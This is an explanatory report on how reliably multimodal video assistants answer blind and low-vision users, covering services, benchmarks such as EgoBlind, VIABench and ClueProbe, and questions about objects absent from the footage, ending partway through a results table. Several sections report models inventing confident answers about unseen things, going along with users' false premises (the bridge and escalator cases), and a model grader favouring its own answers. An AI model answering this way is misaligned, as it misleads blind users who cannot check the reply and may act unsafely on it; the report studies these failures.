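# Video question answering as an aid for blind people: how reliable the answers are, and what happens when the thing asked about is not there

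## What do blind people ask a video assistant, and how does it produce an answer?

In video question answering, a computer system takes a video and a question in ordinary language and answers in words. Blind and low-vision people use it by holding up a phone or wearing a camera and asking aloud about whatever is in front of them. The spoken reply comes from a multimodal model, a large language model that takes images, video or sound as well as text. The video is egocentric, meaning it is filmed from the user's own position, and the user usually can't check the answer by looking.

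### From sighted helpers to live video

In the earliest services, a blind user took a photo, attached a question and waited for an online crowd worker to reply. VizWiz was one of these services, and in 2018 Danna Gurari and colleagues turned its users' photos and questions into a dataset of the same name, which researchers have since used to test AI models. People who cannot see the viewfinder sometimes miss the thing they are asking about, or take a photo too blurred to make it out. Gurari's team kept these questions and labelled them unanswerable, so VizWiz also tests how models handle pictures that don't contain the answer. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoBlind* that the dataset covers only still images and mainly questions about objects.

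Remote sighted assistance replaced the photo with a video call. Be My Eyes connects the caller to a volunteer, and Aira connects them to a paid professional. The helper describes the surroundings or gives directions. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) lists these drawbacks: a professional service can cost around $65 a month, volunteers are not always free, some callers worry about privacy, and the helper has to interpret a moving scene while talking.

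Multimodal models took over part of this work, starting with photos. With apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI, the user takes a picture, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions without involving another person. On 12 December 2024 OpenAI released Advanced Voice with Video, which let ChatGPT subscribers keep the camera running and ask about what it showed, within daily limits. Google began adding camera sharing to Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini app, in March 2025. In April it announced that it was extending the feature to every Gemini app user with a Pixel 9 or Galaxy S25 phone (Sheth, 2025, *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*).

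### What the services offer in December 2026

Blind people who want ChatGPT to watch live video have to use its older Advanced voice mode, which offers video only in the phone apps and only to eligible subscribers. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, the newest mode, Live, can listen and speak at once but accepts only text and still images alongside speech. Although the help page lists 11 December 2026 as the date when Advanced retires and its users move to Live, McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI plans to keep Advanced running for video and screen sharing until Live can handle both, and has given no date for that.

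Guided Vision, a mode of Google's Gemini Live designed specifically for blind users, launched on 1 October 2026 and gives spoken guidance. Since August 2025, Gemini Live had pointed things out by highlighting them on the phone's screen, which doesn't help someone who cannot see it. If Gemini needs a better view, the user now hears an instruction to pan right, tilt down or step back, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*. The mode is intended for tasks such as reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud, matching the colours of clothes and describing an unfamiliar room. It runs on phones with Android 9 or newer, wherever Gemini Live is available. More than 1,000 members of Aira's tester network tried it during development. Aira also interpreted data for tens of thousands of hours to help train it, according to Google's launch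 post, as reported in Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026).

Users can start Guided Vision from TalkBack, Android's screen reader, or from the phone's accessibility menu. *Apps that make a difference*, a guide from the British charity Sight Support West, cautions that people usually need some residual vision to find the button that opens Gemini Live and to aim the camera. The guide is undated, and the new shortcuts and spoken cues may have eased both problems since it was written.

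Google does not offer any of this as a mobility aid. Kay (2026) previewed Guided Vision in *September Android Drop* and told people in a footnote not to use it for navigation or obstacle detection. Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the US National Federation of the Blind, reported that Aira's pilot of an AI interpreter with Google DeepMind also excluded outdoor navigation because of safety concerns and the technology's limits.

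According to Aira, that pilot also worked only through a phone camera, which leaves the user only one hand for a cane or guide dog. Camera glasses and headsets would free the other. According to Google's *Use Gemini Live on Android XR*, people wearing headsets or glasses that run its Android XR system can ask Gemini Live about what is in their view. Envision (2026), a company that makes visual aids for blind people, is working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run a model on the phone itself that answers visual questions.

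### What people ask, and what they film

EgoBlind, a dataset by Xiao and colleagues, is the fullest record of what blind people might want to know from a video. It holds 5,311 questions about 1,329 clips that blind and visually impaired people filmed in daily life. The questions are short, averaging 7.9 words, and rely on words such as "this", "that", "there", "it" and "now", which are hard to interpret without knowing what the video shows when the question is asked. In one clip, a woman runs her hand over a microwave's controls and repeatedly asks "What's this?" Within eighteen seconds, the right answer changes from the timer to the temperature to a high heat setting.

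| Kind of question | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading information | 2,464 | 46% | What floor is the elevator currently on? |
| Safety | 1,260 | 24% | Is it safe to cross the street now? |
| Navigation | 751 | 14% | Where is the entrance to the building? |
| Other resources | 395 | 7% | Is there anyone nearby that I can ask for directions? |
| Using tools | 288 | 5% | How do I turn on the stove? |
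| Social communication | 153 | 3% | Who is the person talking to me? |

Common openings include "where is", "are there any obstacles" and "am I facing". These counts should be read with some caution because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted most of the questions. The researchers found only 541 usable questions spoken in the videos, so they prompted GPT-4o to play a blind user and write thousands more in the six categories above. Sighted reviewers then discarded most of the drafts and edited most of the rest. In China, 111 blind volunteers scored a sample of about 1,500 questions for how likely a blind person would be to ask them, and added roughly 300 of their own.

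The volunteers' scores are probably a better guide to demand than the word counts. Every respondent gave the top mark to "Is it safe to cross the road?", and over 60% gave it to "Is this my taxi?" and "Which bus is coming?" when imagining themselves waiting for a ride. Fewer than half rated "Can you describe the obstacles ahead?" favourably, although obstacles are common in the dataset. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the rating depends on how well people use a white cane. Questions about the home scored lowest. The volunteers explained that they have a mental map of familiar rooms and manage well until something changes, which is one reason a mislaid object can be harder to deal with at home than the furniture.

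Blind people's footage differs from what sighted people record. Xiao and colleagues compared EgoBlind, whose users held a phone or wore a camera on the chest, with Ego4D, a large collection filmed mostly with cameras on sighted people's heads. In EgoBlind, the thing being asked about was often off-centre or out of focus, the picture tilted and shook, and canes, guide dogs or passers-by blocked the view. Many blind people also walk close to a kerb or a wall for safety, which gives the camera an awkward angle on everything else. The resolution was higher than Ego4D's, perhaps because the clips came from people who publish videos online, and someone filming in a hurry at home may well get a worse picture. Even in these clips, the reference answer to about 11% of the questions is "I do not know", because the picture is too poor or the thing asked about had not yet come into frame.

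### From the camera to the spoken answer

Suppose that a blind man about to leave for work sweeps his phone across the kitchen and asks, "Where are my keys?"

The system first picks still frames out of the video, since processing every frame would take too much computation. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini models with 32 frames, spread evenly over the video up to the moment of the question, and InternVL2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, with 8. In a 40-second clip, 8 frames is one every five seconds. If the keys were in view for only one second of the sweep, they may not appear in any frame the model receives. More frames don't always improve the answers. InternVL2.5 outscored open models that received more, and GPT-4o's score fell by only about one percentage point when it received just the frame at the moment of the question, presumably because people mostly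 ask about what is in front of them at that moment.

Each frame is then converted into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. For pictures, a component called a vision encoder cuts the frame into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. Many models shrink the frame first, which removes detail from small objects. In the EgoBlind tests, InternVL2.5 used frames of 448 by 448 pixels, and Video-LLaVA, an older model, used 224 by 224. If the frame shows a stretch of kitchen two and a half metres wide, a bunch of keys six centimetres across is about 11 pixels wide at the larger size and 5 at the smaller. Encoders of this type commonly use squares 14 pixels wide, so a single square can contain both the keys and part of the worktop.

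Next, the system joins the picture tokens to the tokens of the question and any standing instructions from the developer. The model then has to work out which frame, and which part of it, words like "this" and "now" refer to. Xiao and colleagues found that models often relied on the wrong frame, even though their instructions specified that the question was asked at the last one. When a user asked "What is this?" about a billboard at a bus stop, GPT-4o's answer was a mobile phone and Gemini 1.5's was the headrest of a taxi seat.

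The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the frames, the question and the words already written. If someone in a kitchen asks where their keys are, "On the counter, next to the kettle" is a likely answer, and it remains fairly likely when the frames show no keys. The procedure itself doesn't mark which words come from the picture and which come from the model's general knowledge of kitchens. The model produces "I can't see them" in the same way, so that reply has to be likely enough to be chosen over the others.

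In the last step, the system speaks the answer. Some systems write it as text and pass it to a speech synthesiser, while others generate the audio directly. Chang and colleagues note that video assistants tend to give short, conversational replies, whereas photo apps give detailed descriptions. Short replies suit a user in a hurry, but they leave out most of what the model might have reported about the rest of the scene.

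The assistant normally speaks only when asked. If the keys come into view three seconds after its reply, it stays silent until the man asks again. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's video mode had to keep repeating their questions whenever the scene was changing. Two systems are partial exceptions. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* describes a research prototype, developed with Aira's help, that reacts to changes in the scene and can describe what comes into view as the camera moves. Guided Vision can also give cues without a specific request, but they concern where the camera is pointing. In a footnote, Google rules out relying on Guided Vision for proactive warnings, such as an unrequested alert about a step ahead.

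### Five situations in a search for keys

The man's question can meet quite different circumstances, and a good answer in one of them would be a bad answer in another.

**The keys are in view.** They are on the table, in the middle of the frame and in good light, so the model only has to find them and tell the man where they are. "On the table, just left of your mug" is more useful than "on the table" because it tells him where to put his hand. Current systems do best in cases like this. One of Chang and colleagues' participants, who has low vision, held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and ChatGPT correctly picked the one labelled 70%.

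**The keys are in the room but out of frame.** They may be on a shelf that the camera has not reached yet. From the video, the system can justifiably say only that no keys are in view, and ideally it also suggests where to point the phone next. Or the camera may have passed the shelf before the man turned round. To help him, the system must have kept the earlier frame and must work out where the shelf is relative to him now. In an EgoBlind clip, a user asks the way to an escalator that the camera has already passed and is now behind the user, and none of the models gave the right direction.

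Some products are meant to fill this gap by remembering where things are. Braille Monitor reported that the AI in Aira's pilot could do this, giving misplaced keys as an example. Google's version is more limited. Kay describes a feature that lets people tell Gemini where they have put a spare key, with a photo if they like, and ask for the location later. This works only if the user thought to mention the key when putting it down.

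Sometimes the assistant has no current video. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains that the camera turns off when the user leaves the app or the screen locks, and that it does not come back on by itself. The conversation can continue while the phone is locked, so someone who cannot see the screen could ask about a room that the phone has stopped filming.

**The keys are in frame but unreadable.** Glare hides them, or the picture is blurred, or the man is holding the whole bunch and wants the one whose tag says "shed". An honest answer would be that something is there but the picture is not clear enough to identify it, followed by a suggestion of what might help. The suggestion needs careful wording. ChatGPT asked one of Chang and colleagues' participants to angle a label to reduce the glare, and the participant did not know how. A plainer instruction, to tilt it away from the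 light, worked, and ChatGPT read out the label.

Suppose a blind man films his kitchen and asks "Where are my keys?", but he left them at the office. This is an absent-object question, one about something that does not appear in the video the system has received. It would also be one if the keys were on a kitchen shelf he had not filmed. The model cannot tell these two situations apart, because in both it has frames of a kitchen with no keys in them. The video can support the answer "not on the table", but it can support "not in the kitchen" only if the camera has covered the whole kitchen and there are no closed drawers. The most useful reply lists the places the camera has covered, so that the man knows whether to keep looking.

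**The request is not about the scene.** The man gives up and says, "Ring my sister, she has the spare set," or he trips over a chair during the search and calls for help. These requests are out of scope because no description of the video can satisfy them. What happens next depends on what the developer has connected to the model. Google lists calendars, task lists and home devices among the services Gemini Live can work with. Aira's pilot could pass the session to a human interpreter when a task was beyond the AI or the caller asked for a person.

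## How accurate are the answers when the thing asked about is in view?

The search for the keys should be easiest for a model when they are in front of the camera. But on EgoBlind, a dataset of blind people's own videos, the best model answered only about six in ten questions correctly, while sighted people who watched the same clips got nearly nine in ten right. Several tests suggest that models name common household objects fairly well, are less reliable about where a thing is, and do worst when they have to warn of a hazard without being asked.

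### Six right answers in ten

To build EgoBlind, Xiao and colleagues downloaded 478 long videos that blind and visually impaired people had published on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok. They cut these into clips averaging 40 seconds and removed heavily edited or obviously staged passages. The paper's abstract gives the total as 1,392 videos, but its tables give 1,329, which is the sum of the 673 training clips and 656 test clips.

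The sighted reviewers kept 5,080 of the 16,560 questions that GPT-4o drafted, and the team later dropped those that the blind volunteers had rated least plausible. To produce the reference answers, three or four university students watched each clip. Only one of them could see GPT-4o's suggested answer, which limits GPT-4o's influence on what counts as correct.

Cutting the footage off at the moment of the question matches live use. It also keeps the answer out of the clip, because in the original videos someone, such as a companion, often then answers the question. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, compares each answer with the reference answers and marks it right if it matches any of them.

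Xiao's team tested 16 models in this way on 2,565 questions. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored highest. For comparison, three students who had not worked on the dataset also answered the questions.

| Kind of question | Sighted people | GPT-4o | Best model for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91.9% | 58.8% | 65.8% (LLaVA-OneVision) |
| Navigation | 83.1% | 52.6% | 52.6% (GPT-4o) |
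| Reading information | 87.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Using tools | 70.4% | 66.4% | 72.5% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, InternVL2.5-26B) |
| Other resources | 96.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Social communication | 94.7% | 47.2% | 58.3% (LLaVA-OneVision) |
| All questions | 87.4% | 59.3% | 59.3% (GPT-4o) |

These scores mostly concern things in view, but they also include the questions whose reference answer is "I do not know".

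On safety questions, GPT-4o was wrong about four times in ten and people about once in twelve. Many of these questions call for a yes or a no, so the model could have got some right by guessing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, rewrote EgoBlind's reference answers to suit blind users better and retested twelve older open models. The best, InternVL2.5-8B, got 54.4% overall and 59% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half. The same model reached 67.0% overall after extra training on this kind of video.

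Answers about safety also depend on seeing movement. When Xiao's team gave three models a single frame instead of the video, the models' safety scores fell by six to eight points, far more than their overall scores did. This is probably because one frame can show a car but gives little sign of whether it is slowing down.

Navigation was the hardest category for almost every model. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that did best on safety, got only 29.5% of navigation questions right.

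Tool use is the only category in which some models beat people. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the models' broad knowledge of appliances. The length of the reference answers may also contribute. They average 12 words for tool use, compared with four to six in the other categories, so a person who explains a stove correctly but in different words is more likely to give an answer that doesn't match the reference.

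The main results come from questions in English, although the people who filmed the videos live in mainland China. When the researchers put half the test questions to four models in Chinese, scores fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points.

### Everyday objects and assistive ones

Naming an object is about the simplest thing a user can ask for, and how well models do it depends on how common the object is. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested seven open models on 1,036 clips from ORBIT, a collection of videos of household objects filmed by blind and low-vision people. Everyday objects such as a TV remote appear in 880 clips, and assistive ones such as a Braille display in 156.

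The models scored between 52% and 70% on everyday objects and between 21% and 44% on assistive ones. Every model scored at least 20 percentage points lower on the assistive objects. In one clip, the object was a liquid level indicator, a device that hangs on the rim of a cup and signals when the drink is near the top. The question described it as an assistive measuring device, but the answer was "Measuring cup".

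Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that assistive objects are rare in models' training data. People who own a level indicator will usually know it by touch, so it does little harm if a model misnames it while they are holding it. The error matters more when they ask the assistant to find it on a crowded worktop, because a model that mistakes it for a measuring cup may report that it isn't there.

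The same researchers wrote questions about 98 of the ORBIT videos. Some were about an object's colour, shape or number, some about its position, and some about things that were not in the videos. All seven models scored 5 to 15 points lower on position than on colour, shape or number. One question was "Where are my keys?" The reference answer was that they were in the corner of the doormat, next to a slipper, and one model answered "on mat". This is correct and narrows the search, but the user still has to feel over the whole mat.

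Models can fail to read text even when it is in the frame. In one EgoBlind clip, a woman in a lift asks which floor button she has pressed. It is the third. Her hand partly covers the button, but a person can work out the answer by watching the hand move up from the first-floor button. Xiao and colleagues list the replies of twelve models, and none gave the right answer. Five replies named the first floor and three named the tenth. The other four, the only ones that would have prompted her to check, were some form of "I don't know".

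### Why direction and distance are hard

A simple question about direction can require several steps, as in the EgoBlind clip where the camera has already passed the escalator. A model has to find the earlier frame that shows the escalator, note which side it was on, estimate how far the user has walked and turned since, and work out the direction from the user's current position. Suppose the escalator was 30 degrees to the right when the camera passed it, and the user then turned 120 degrees to the left. It is now 150 degrees to the right, behind the user's right shoulder. The reference answers are "Behind you" and "On your right rear".

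Sampling makes this harder because a person can turn all the way around in the five seconds that may separate one frame from the next. If two frames share no landmark, they don't show whether the user turned left or right. Even 32 frames from a 40-second clip leave gaps of more than a second. A phone's motion sensors could measure the turn directly, but the models in these tests received only the frames.

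More recent work by Li and colleagues supports this. In one clip, the user turns sharply and the direction of an exit changes, and every model they tried got the new direction wrong. InternVL2.5-8B did worst on questions beginning with "where", scoring 38.5%, and extra training raised that only to 50%. When the team shuffled the frames given to three models it had trained on such videos, accuracy fell by 0.2, 1.5 and 3.1 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use the order of events, but such small drops suggest that the models use it very little, or that few of the questions require it, though the escalator question does.

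Distance raises a different problem because a picture from a single camera has no scale. A small box nearby and a large box further off can fill the same part of the frame, so the model has to estimate distance from the usual size of such objects and from their surroundings. EgoBlind provides little evidence of how well models do this. Its grading instructions list "About ten meters to your left front" as an acceptable match for "Left front", so a model can make up the distance and still be marked correct.

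An answer can match the scene but not help the user move safely, for example when it describes the scene from the wrong point of view. When a user in EgoBlind asked where the bus stop was, every model placed it on the right side of the road or street. That may be correct on a map, but it doesn't help someone who cannot see which way the road runs. The reference answer is "Directly in front of you". Another user asked whether there was a road ahead, and every model correctly answered yes, but obstacles blocked the way and the user needed to move to the right.

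### Guidance and warnings during a walk

EgoBlind tests single answers to single questions. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two tasks that are closer to what a sighted companion does. It has 761 videos, totalling about 47 hours. Visually impaired people filmed 530, and sighted annotators acted out the other 231 because the researchers found little public footage of people following step-by-step guidance.

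In the question task, a model answers using the footage up to the moment the question is asked, as in EgoBlind. In the guidance task, it gives one instruction after another until the user has reached a goal, such as reading a display. In the third task, proactive warning, it watches video of a walk and has to decide when to speak.

| Model | Questions | Step-by-step guidance | Proactive warnings |
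|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 62.9 | 51.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 58.8 | 43.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 56.6 | 43.5 | 19.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025, open) | 39.5 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

These figures are average scores out of 100, not percentages of correct answers. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the reference answer, so a half-right answer gets partial credit, unlike in EgoBlind.

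The guidance scores are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the researchers gave the model the correct version of every earlier instruction before it produced the next one. A mistake at the second step therefore could not affect the third. One request in this task was to check the remaining time on a washing machine whose display was too far away to read. GPT-5 told the user to bring the camera closer and reduce the glare. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly said that 25 minutes remained. Two open models replied that the display was visible on the machine, which does not help a user who cannot see it.

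For each event, annotators marked the earliest moment at which a warning would be useful and the last moment at which the user could still act on it. The model has to give its warning between the two. GPT-5 then grades the wording, checking details such as what the obstacle is and where it is. A missed event counts as zero in the average, so a score of 21.9 could come from catching 22% of the events and describing them perfectly, or from catching 44% and getting the descriptions half right. InternVL3.5-8B was closer to the second case, catching 43% of the events and scoring 18.5.

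For most obstacles, the useful zone extends 1.5 to 2 metres ahead and about half a metre to either side. A user walking slowly, at one metre per second, would reach an obstacle in that zone within two seconds. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames, and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. Even a correct warning from either model would have come after the user reached the obstacle. Commercial services may respond faster.

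A missed warning is also hard to notice, because the assistant is silent both when the path is clear and when it has failed to detect a step. A user who comes to assume that silence means the path is clear is worse off than one who never expected a warning.

A white cane already finds many nearby obstacles, so warnings should be most valuable for things a cane cannot detect. GPT-5 did badly on these. It scored 8.7 on pedestrian traffic lights and 6.0 on keeping the user inside a crossing, compared with 18.9 on nearby obstacles, 26.2 on small steps and 41.7 on full staircases. When the user drifted off course, it scored 16.0. No single sub-score should carry much weight, because they vary considerably between models. On full staircases, for example, GPT-4o scored 55.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.0.

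The set-up may explain part of the low totals. For this task, Liu's team sent the three commercial models one still frame at a time, without the frames before it, and a single frame can't show that someone is veering to the left. But when the researchers gave nine of the open models the 32 frames just before each event, and in effect told them that something needed saying, those models still scored only 4 to 10 on drifting off course, compared with 37 to 68 on describing entrances and exits.

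Constant warnings don't solve the problem either. LiveCC, an open model designed to comment on live video, spoke at the right time for 75.8% of events because it talked almost constantly. Most of its output was a running description of the scene, and it scored 3.1. The timing measure doesn't penalize needless warnings, though someone listening for traffic would certainly notice them.

### What a model-graded score hides

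In EgoBlind, a model loses one mark for calling pink sandals blue, and the same for saying a road is safe to cross while a car is coming. Looking at the safety category separately helps only a little, because Xiao and colleagues report a single safety figure. It counts telling someone to wait at an empty road, which delays them by a few seconds, the same as telling them to walk into traffic, which could kill them. A model that scores 58.8% on safety might therefore be far too cautious or far too bold.

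The grader also makes mistakes. GPT-4o mini receives the question, the reference answers and the answer to be graded, but not the video. To check it, Xiao's team had people grade Gemini 2.0's answers to 30% of the test questions. The people and the grader agreed on 88% of these answers. (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73.) In 10% of cases the grader accepted an answer that people had rejected, and in 2% it rejected one they had accepted. On this sample, the grader gave Gemini 2.0 a score of about 44%, while people would have given it about 36%. If the grader overrated the other models by a similar amount, their published scores are several points too high. The team had also adjusted the grader's instructions to bring its grades closer to the human ones, so agreement might be lower on new answers.

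Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested scored well on tool questions under this kind of grading by giving long answers that listed several possibilities. If the question is how to open a door, an answer that mentions both a button and a handle can match the reference, but the user still doesn't know which to reach for. The three models that Li's team had trained on such videos also got 27% to 31% of the questions right even when they received no video.

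Liu and colleagues tried to grade answers more strictly where safety is at stake. They point out that a grader that only compares wording could give most of the credit to an answer that describes an escalator almost perfectly but gets its operating status wrong. They therefore instruct GPT-5, the grader, on which details matter for each kind of warning. However, the final averages still treat all events alike, and GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as the other models'. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro by four points on questions, a gap small enough that the choice of grader could account for it.

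*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that such graders are unreliable on assistance for blind people. The researchers planted a single error in each of a set of correct answers, such as a false assurance that the path was safe, and asked seven models to identify the kind of error from a list of twelve. Each model could name two kinds, but the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, included the right one in only 52.6% of cases. It had particular trouble with answers that left out something important, and failing to mention a step is as dangerous for a blind user as misdescribing it.

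When GPT-5.4 had to choose between its own answer and the reference, it chose its own in 94.2% of pairs, whichever came first. Zhao and colleagues treat this as bias towards its own work. Some of those answers may have been better than the references, so the figure probably overstates the bias. Grading is also easier in EgoBlind and VIABench, because the graders can compare each answer with a reference. Still, a gap of a few points between two models on these tests doesn't establish which is safer to use.

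### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published EgoBlind or VIABench scores for a model released in 2026. The figures above are for GPT-4o, GPT-5, the Gemini 2.5 models and open models of the same age or older, and people who use an assistant in December 2026 may well have a more accurate one. But newer models do not necessarily score higher. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Egocentric Video Understanding on EgoBlind*, lists the 2025 open models Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5 at about 48%, below the 53.5% that Xiao's team measured for the older InternVL2.5-8B. Differences in model size or test set-up could explain the gap.

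The closest to an up-to-date result is from *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), which has 2,201 questions about objects that may affect the camera wearer's passage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all eight reported measures, by 3 to 25 points. Astra scored between 44% and 91%, depending on the measure. Progress on this kind of task is therefore quick but uneven, and the older scores probably understate what the newest models can do with blind people's videos.

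## How often do models answer when the thing asked about is not there?

If a blind man asks where his keys are and he has left them at the office, the model should tell him that no keys are in view. Seven open models from 2024 rarely gave this kind of answer when researchers asked them similar questions about videos that blind people had filmed. Two commercial models released in 2026 do better, but they were tested on sighted people's videos and still declined fewer than half of the questions that could not be answered from the footage.

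A user can ask about an absent object in two ways. "Is there a mug on the table?" asks whether the object is there, so the model only has to answer no. "What colour is the mug?" assumes there is a mug, so a correct reply has to contradict the question. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), a study of errors in models that interpret images, treats this as a separate demand, because the model has to detect that the object is missing without being asked whether it is there. The same applies to "Where are my keys?" and most other questions people ask when they have lost something.

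### Things missing from household videos

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran the most direct test on blind people's footage. They used 98 ORBIT "clutter" videos, which show an object among other things and so look more like an ordinary room than the clips of an object by itself. Three of the researchers wrote 882 questions about the videos, with 294 each on description, position and something the video does not show.

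One of those 294 questions is "What does this parcel say?" The right reply is that the video doesn't show enough to tell, but a model answered "Amazon". Many parcels say Amazon, so a blind person would have little reason to doubt the answer.

The researchers graded the answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It compares each answer with a single reference answer and rates it from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages of these ratings, rescaled to 0–100, so half-right answers get partial credit, as in VIABench.

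| Model | Description | Position | Things not in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5-MPO | 67.7 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0 | 49.7 | 13.4 |

LLaVA-Video was the best at describing what was there, but it did worst when the thing asked about was missing. Its score of 7.7 in those cases is equivalent to about 23 fully correct answers out of 294. Someone who chose an assistant for the quality of its descriptions would therefore have picked the model least likely to report that something was not visible.

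The scores are probably somewhat too low because of how the researchers wrote the reference answers. Their guidelines give "Is there an X in the image?" as a template for these questions and set the same reference answer for all of them, that the video does not contain enough information. A correct "No" to "Is there a kettle?" doesn't match that reference, so the grader may have marked it down. The guidelines are also inconsistent, since they give "No" as a sample answer to a question about mangoes next to a toy. Karamolegkou and colleagues don't report how many of the 294 questions can be answered with a plain "no", so the size of the effect is unknown.

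It can't explain replies like "Amazon", though, and the researchers say the models consistently gave concrete answers. Most of the models also stayed at or below 50 when explicitly told to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate.

### What blind people's own questions add

EgoBlind does not report a separate score for questions whose reference answer is "I do not know", in either the main results or the appendices, so it does not provide a second measurement. About one question in ten is of this kind, and Xiao and colleagues kept them to see whether models would decline to answer. The instructions also told every model that it could say "I don't know".

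The overall scores don't show how often models answer when the thing asked about is not there. Suppose that 10.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, as in the dataset as a whole. GPT-4o's overall score of 59.3% could then mean that it got every unanswerable question wrong and 66% of the rest right, or every unanswerable question right and 54% of the rest. A model that never declined to answer could still score 89%.

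One in ten is also a poor guide to how often a blind person asks about something the camera has not captured. GPT-4o drafted most of the questions using frames from the same videos, so it probably asked mostly about things that appear in them. A blind person looking for a lost object has to ask without knowing whether it is in view.

Xiao and colleagues describe one false-premise question in detail. A blind user asks, "How do I get to the nearest bridge?" while standing on it. The bridge is in the scene, but the question implies that it is somewhere else. The reference answers state that the user is already on the bridge, but none of the models pointed this out. Some replied "I do not know", while others gave directions, such as to walk straight on or take the boat.

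EgoBlind grades all these replies as equally wrong, but "I do not know" at least leaves the user free to ask someone else. A user who walks straight on will leave the bridge they were looking for, and will probably keep going. The researchers call the failure sycophancy, meaning that the models went along with the user's assumption, and consider open models especially prone to it. They don't count how many of EgoBlind's questions contain a false premise or how often each model accepted one.

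VIABench, the benchmark that also tests warnings during a walk, has a similar case. The user is on a fixed staircase between two escalators and asks, "Why isn't this escalator moving? Is there a power outage?" Liu and colleagues print the replies of four models:

| Model | Reply, in summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | These are fixed stairs. There are escalators on both sides; move over until you feel a handrail, and step on if it is moving. |
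| Gemini 2.5 Pro | You are on a fixed staircase, with escalators to your left and right. |
| InternVL3.5-8B | The escalator may have a fault or be under maintenance. Nothing indicates a power cut. |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The escalator may be out of service. Check with the station staff. |

The two open models made up a reason for a fault in an escalator that the user was not standing on. InternVL's reply is particularly misleading because it rejects the power cut for lack of evidence, which suggests that the model has checked the rest of the question too.

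GPT-5 and Gemini corrected the user, but neither reply is quite as good as the reference answer, which is that the available escalator is the one on the right. GPT-5's advice to try either side and step on if the handrail is moving could have been dangerous if the left escalator was running towards the user.

This comparison is only one example. Liu and colleagues claim that in general commercial models are much better at rejecting questions that conflict with the scene, but they don't report how many such questions they asked or how the models scored on them. The commercial models' higher overall scores on VIABench support this claim, but they are weak evidence about false premises because they cover every kind of question. Gemini detected the false premise in the stairs example, but it also misread the distant washing machine display.

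### Models from 2026

The newest test of this kind is ClueProbe, from November 2026. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,721 questions, which people wrote about 598 short, silent clips. Half of the clips show people at home, filmed from across the room, and half come from Ego4D's wearable cameras. Everyone filming could see, so the footage lacks some of the problems of blind people's videos, but as in those videos, the camera often misses what the question is about.

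For 631 of the questions, nothing in the clip points to an answer. The researchers sorted these questions by the reason. The answer may be out of frame or hidden, like the hair colour of a person wearing a head camera. It may be in view but too small or blurred, like the product name on a distant bucket. Or it may come before or after the clip, like how long someone will boil some greens.

The instructions, which were close to what an ordinary user might say, were to answer briefly and directly from the video only. They did not mention that the model could decline. A second language model sorted the replies into answers, hedged guesses and refusals, and its labels matched a human's on 195 of 200 replies. This method avoids the problem with the household videos, where a sensible "no" might have counted as a failure.

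| Model | Correct when the answer is in view | Declined: out of frame or hidden | Declined: too small or blurred | Declined: before or after the clip | Declined: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97.7% | 57.1% | 39.4% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% | 50.8% | 20.8% | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 94.4% | 21.9% | 35.6% | 9.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 88.6% | 9.2% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 10.6% |
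| LLaVA-Video-7B (open) | 86.2% | 2.8% | 11.3% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (open) | 87.9% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

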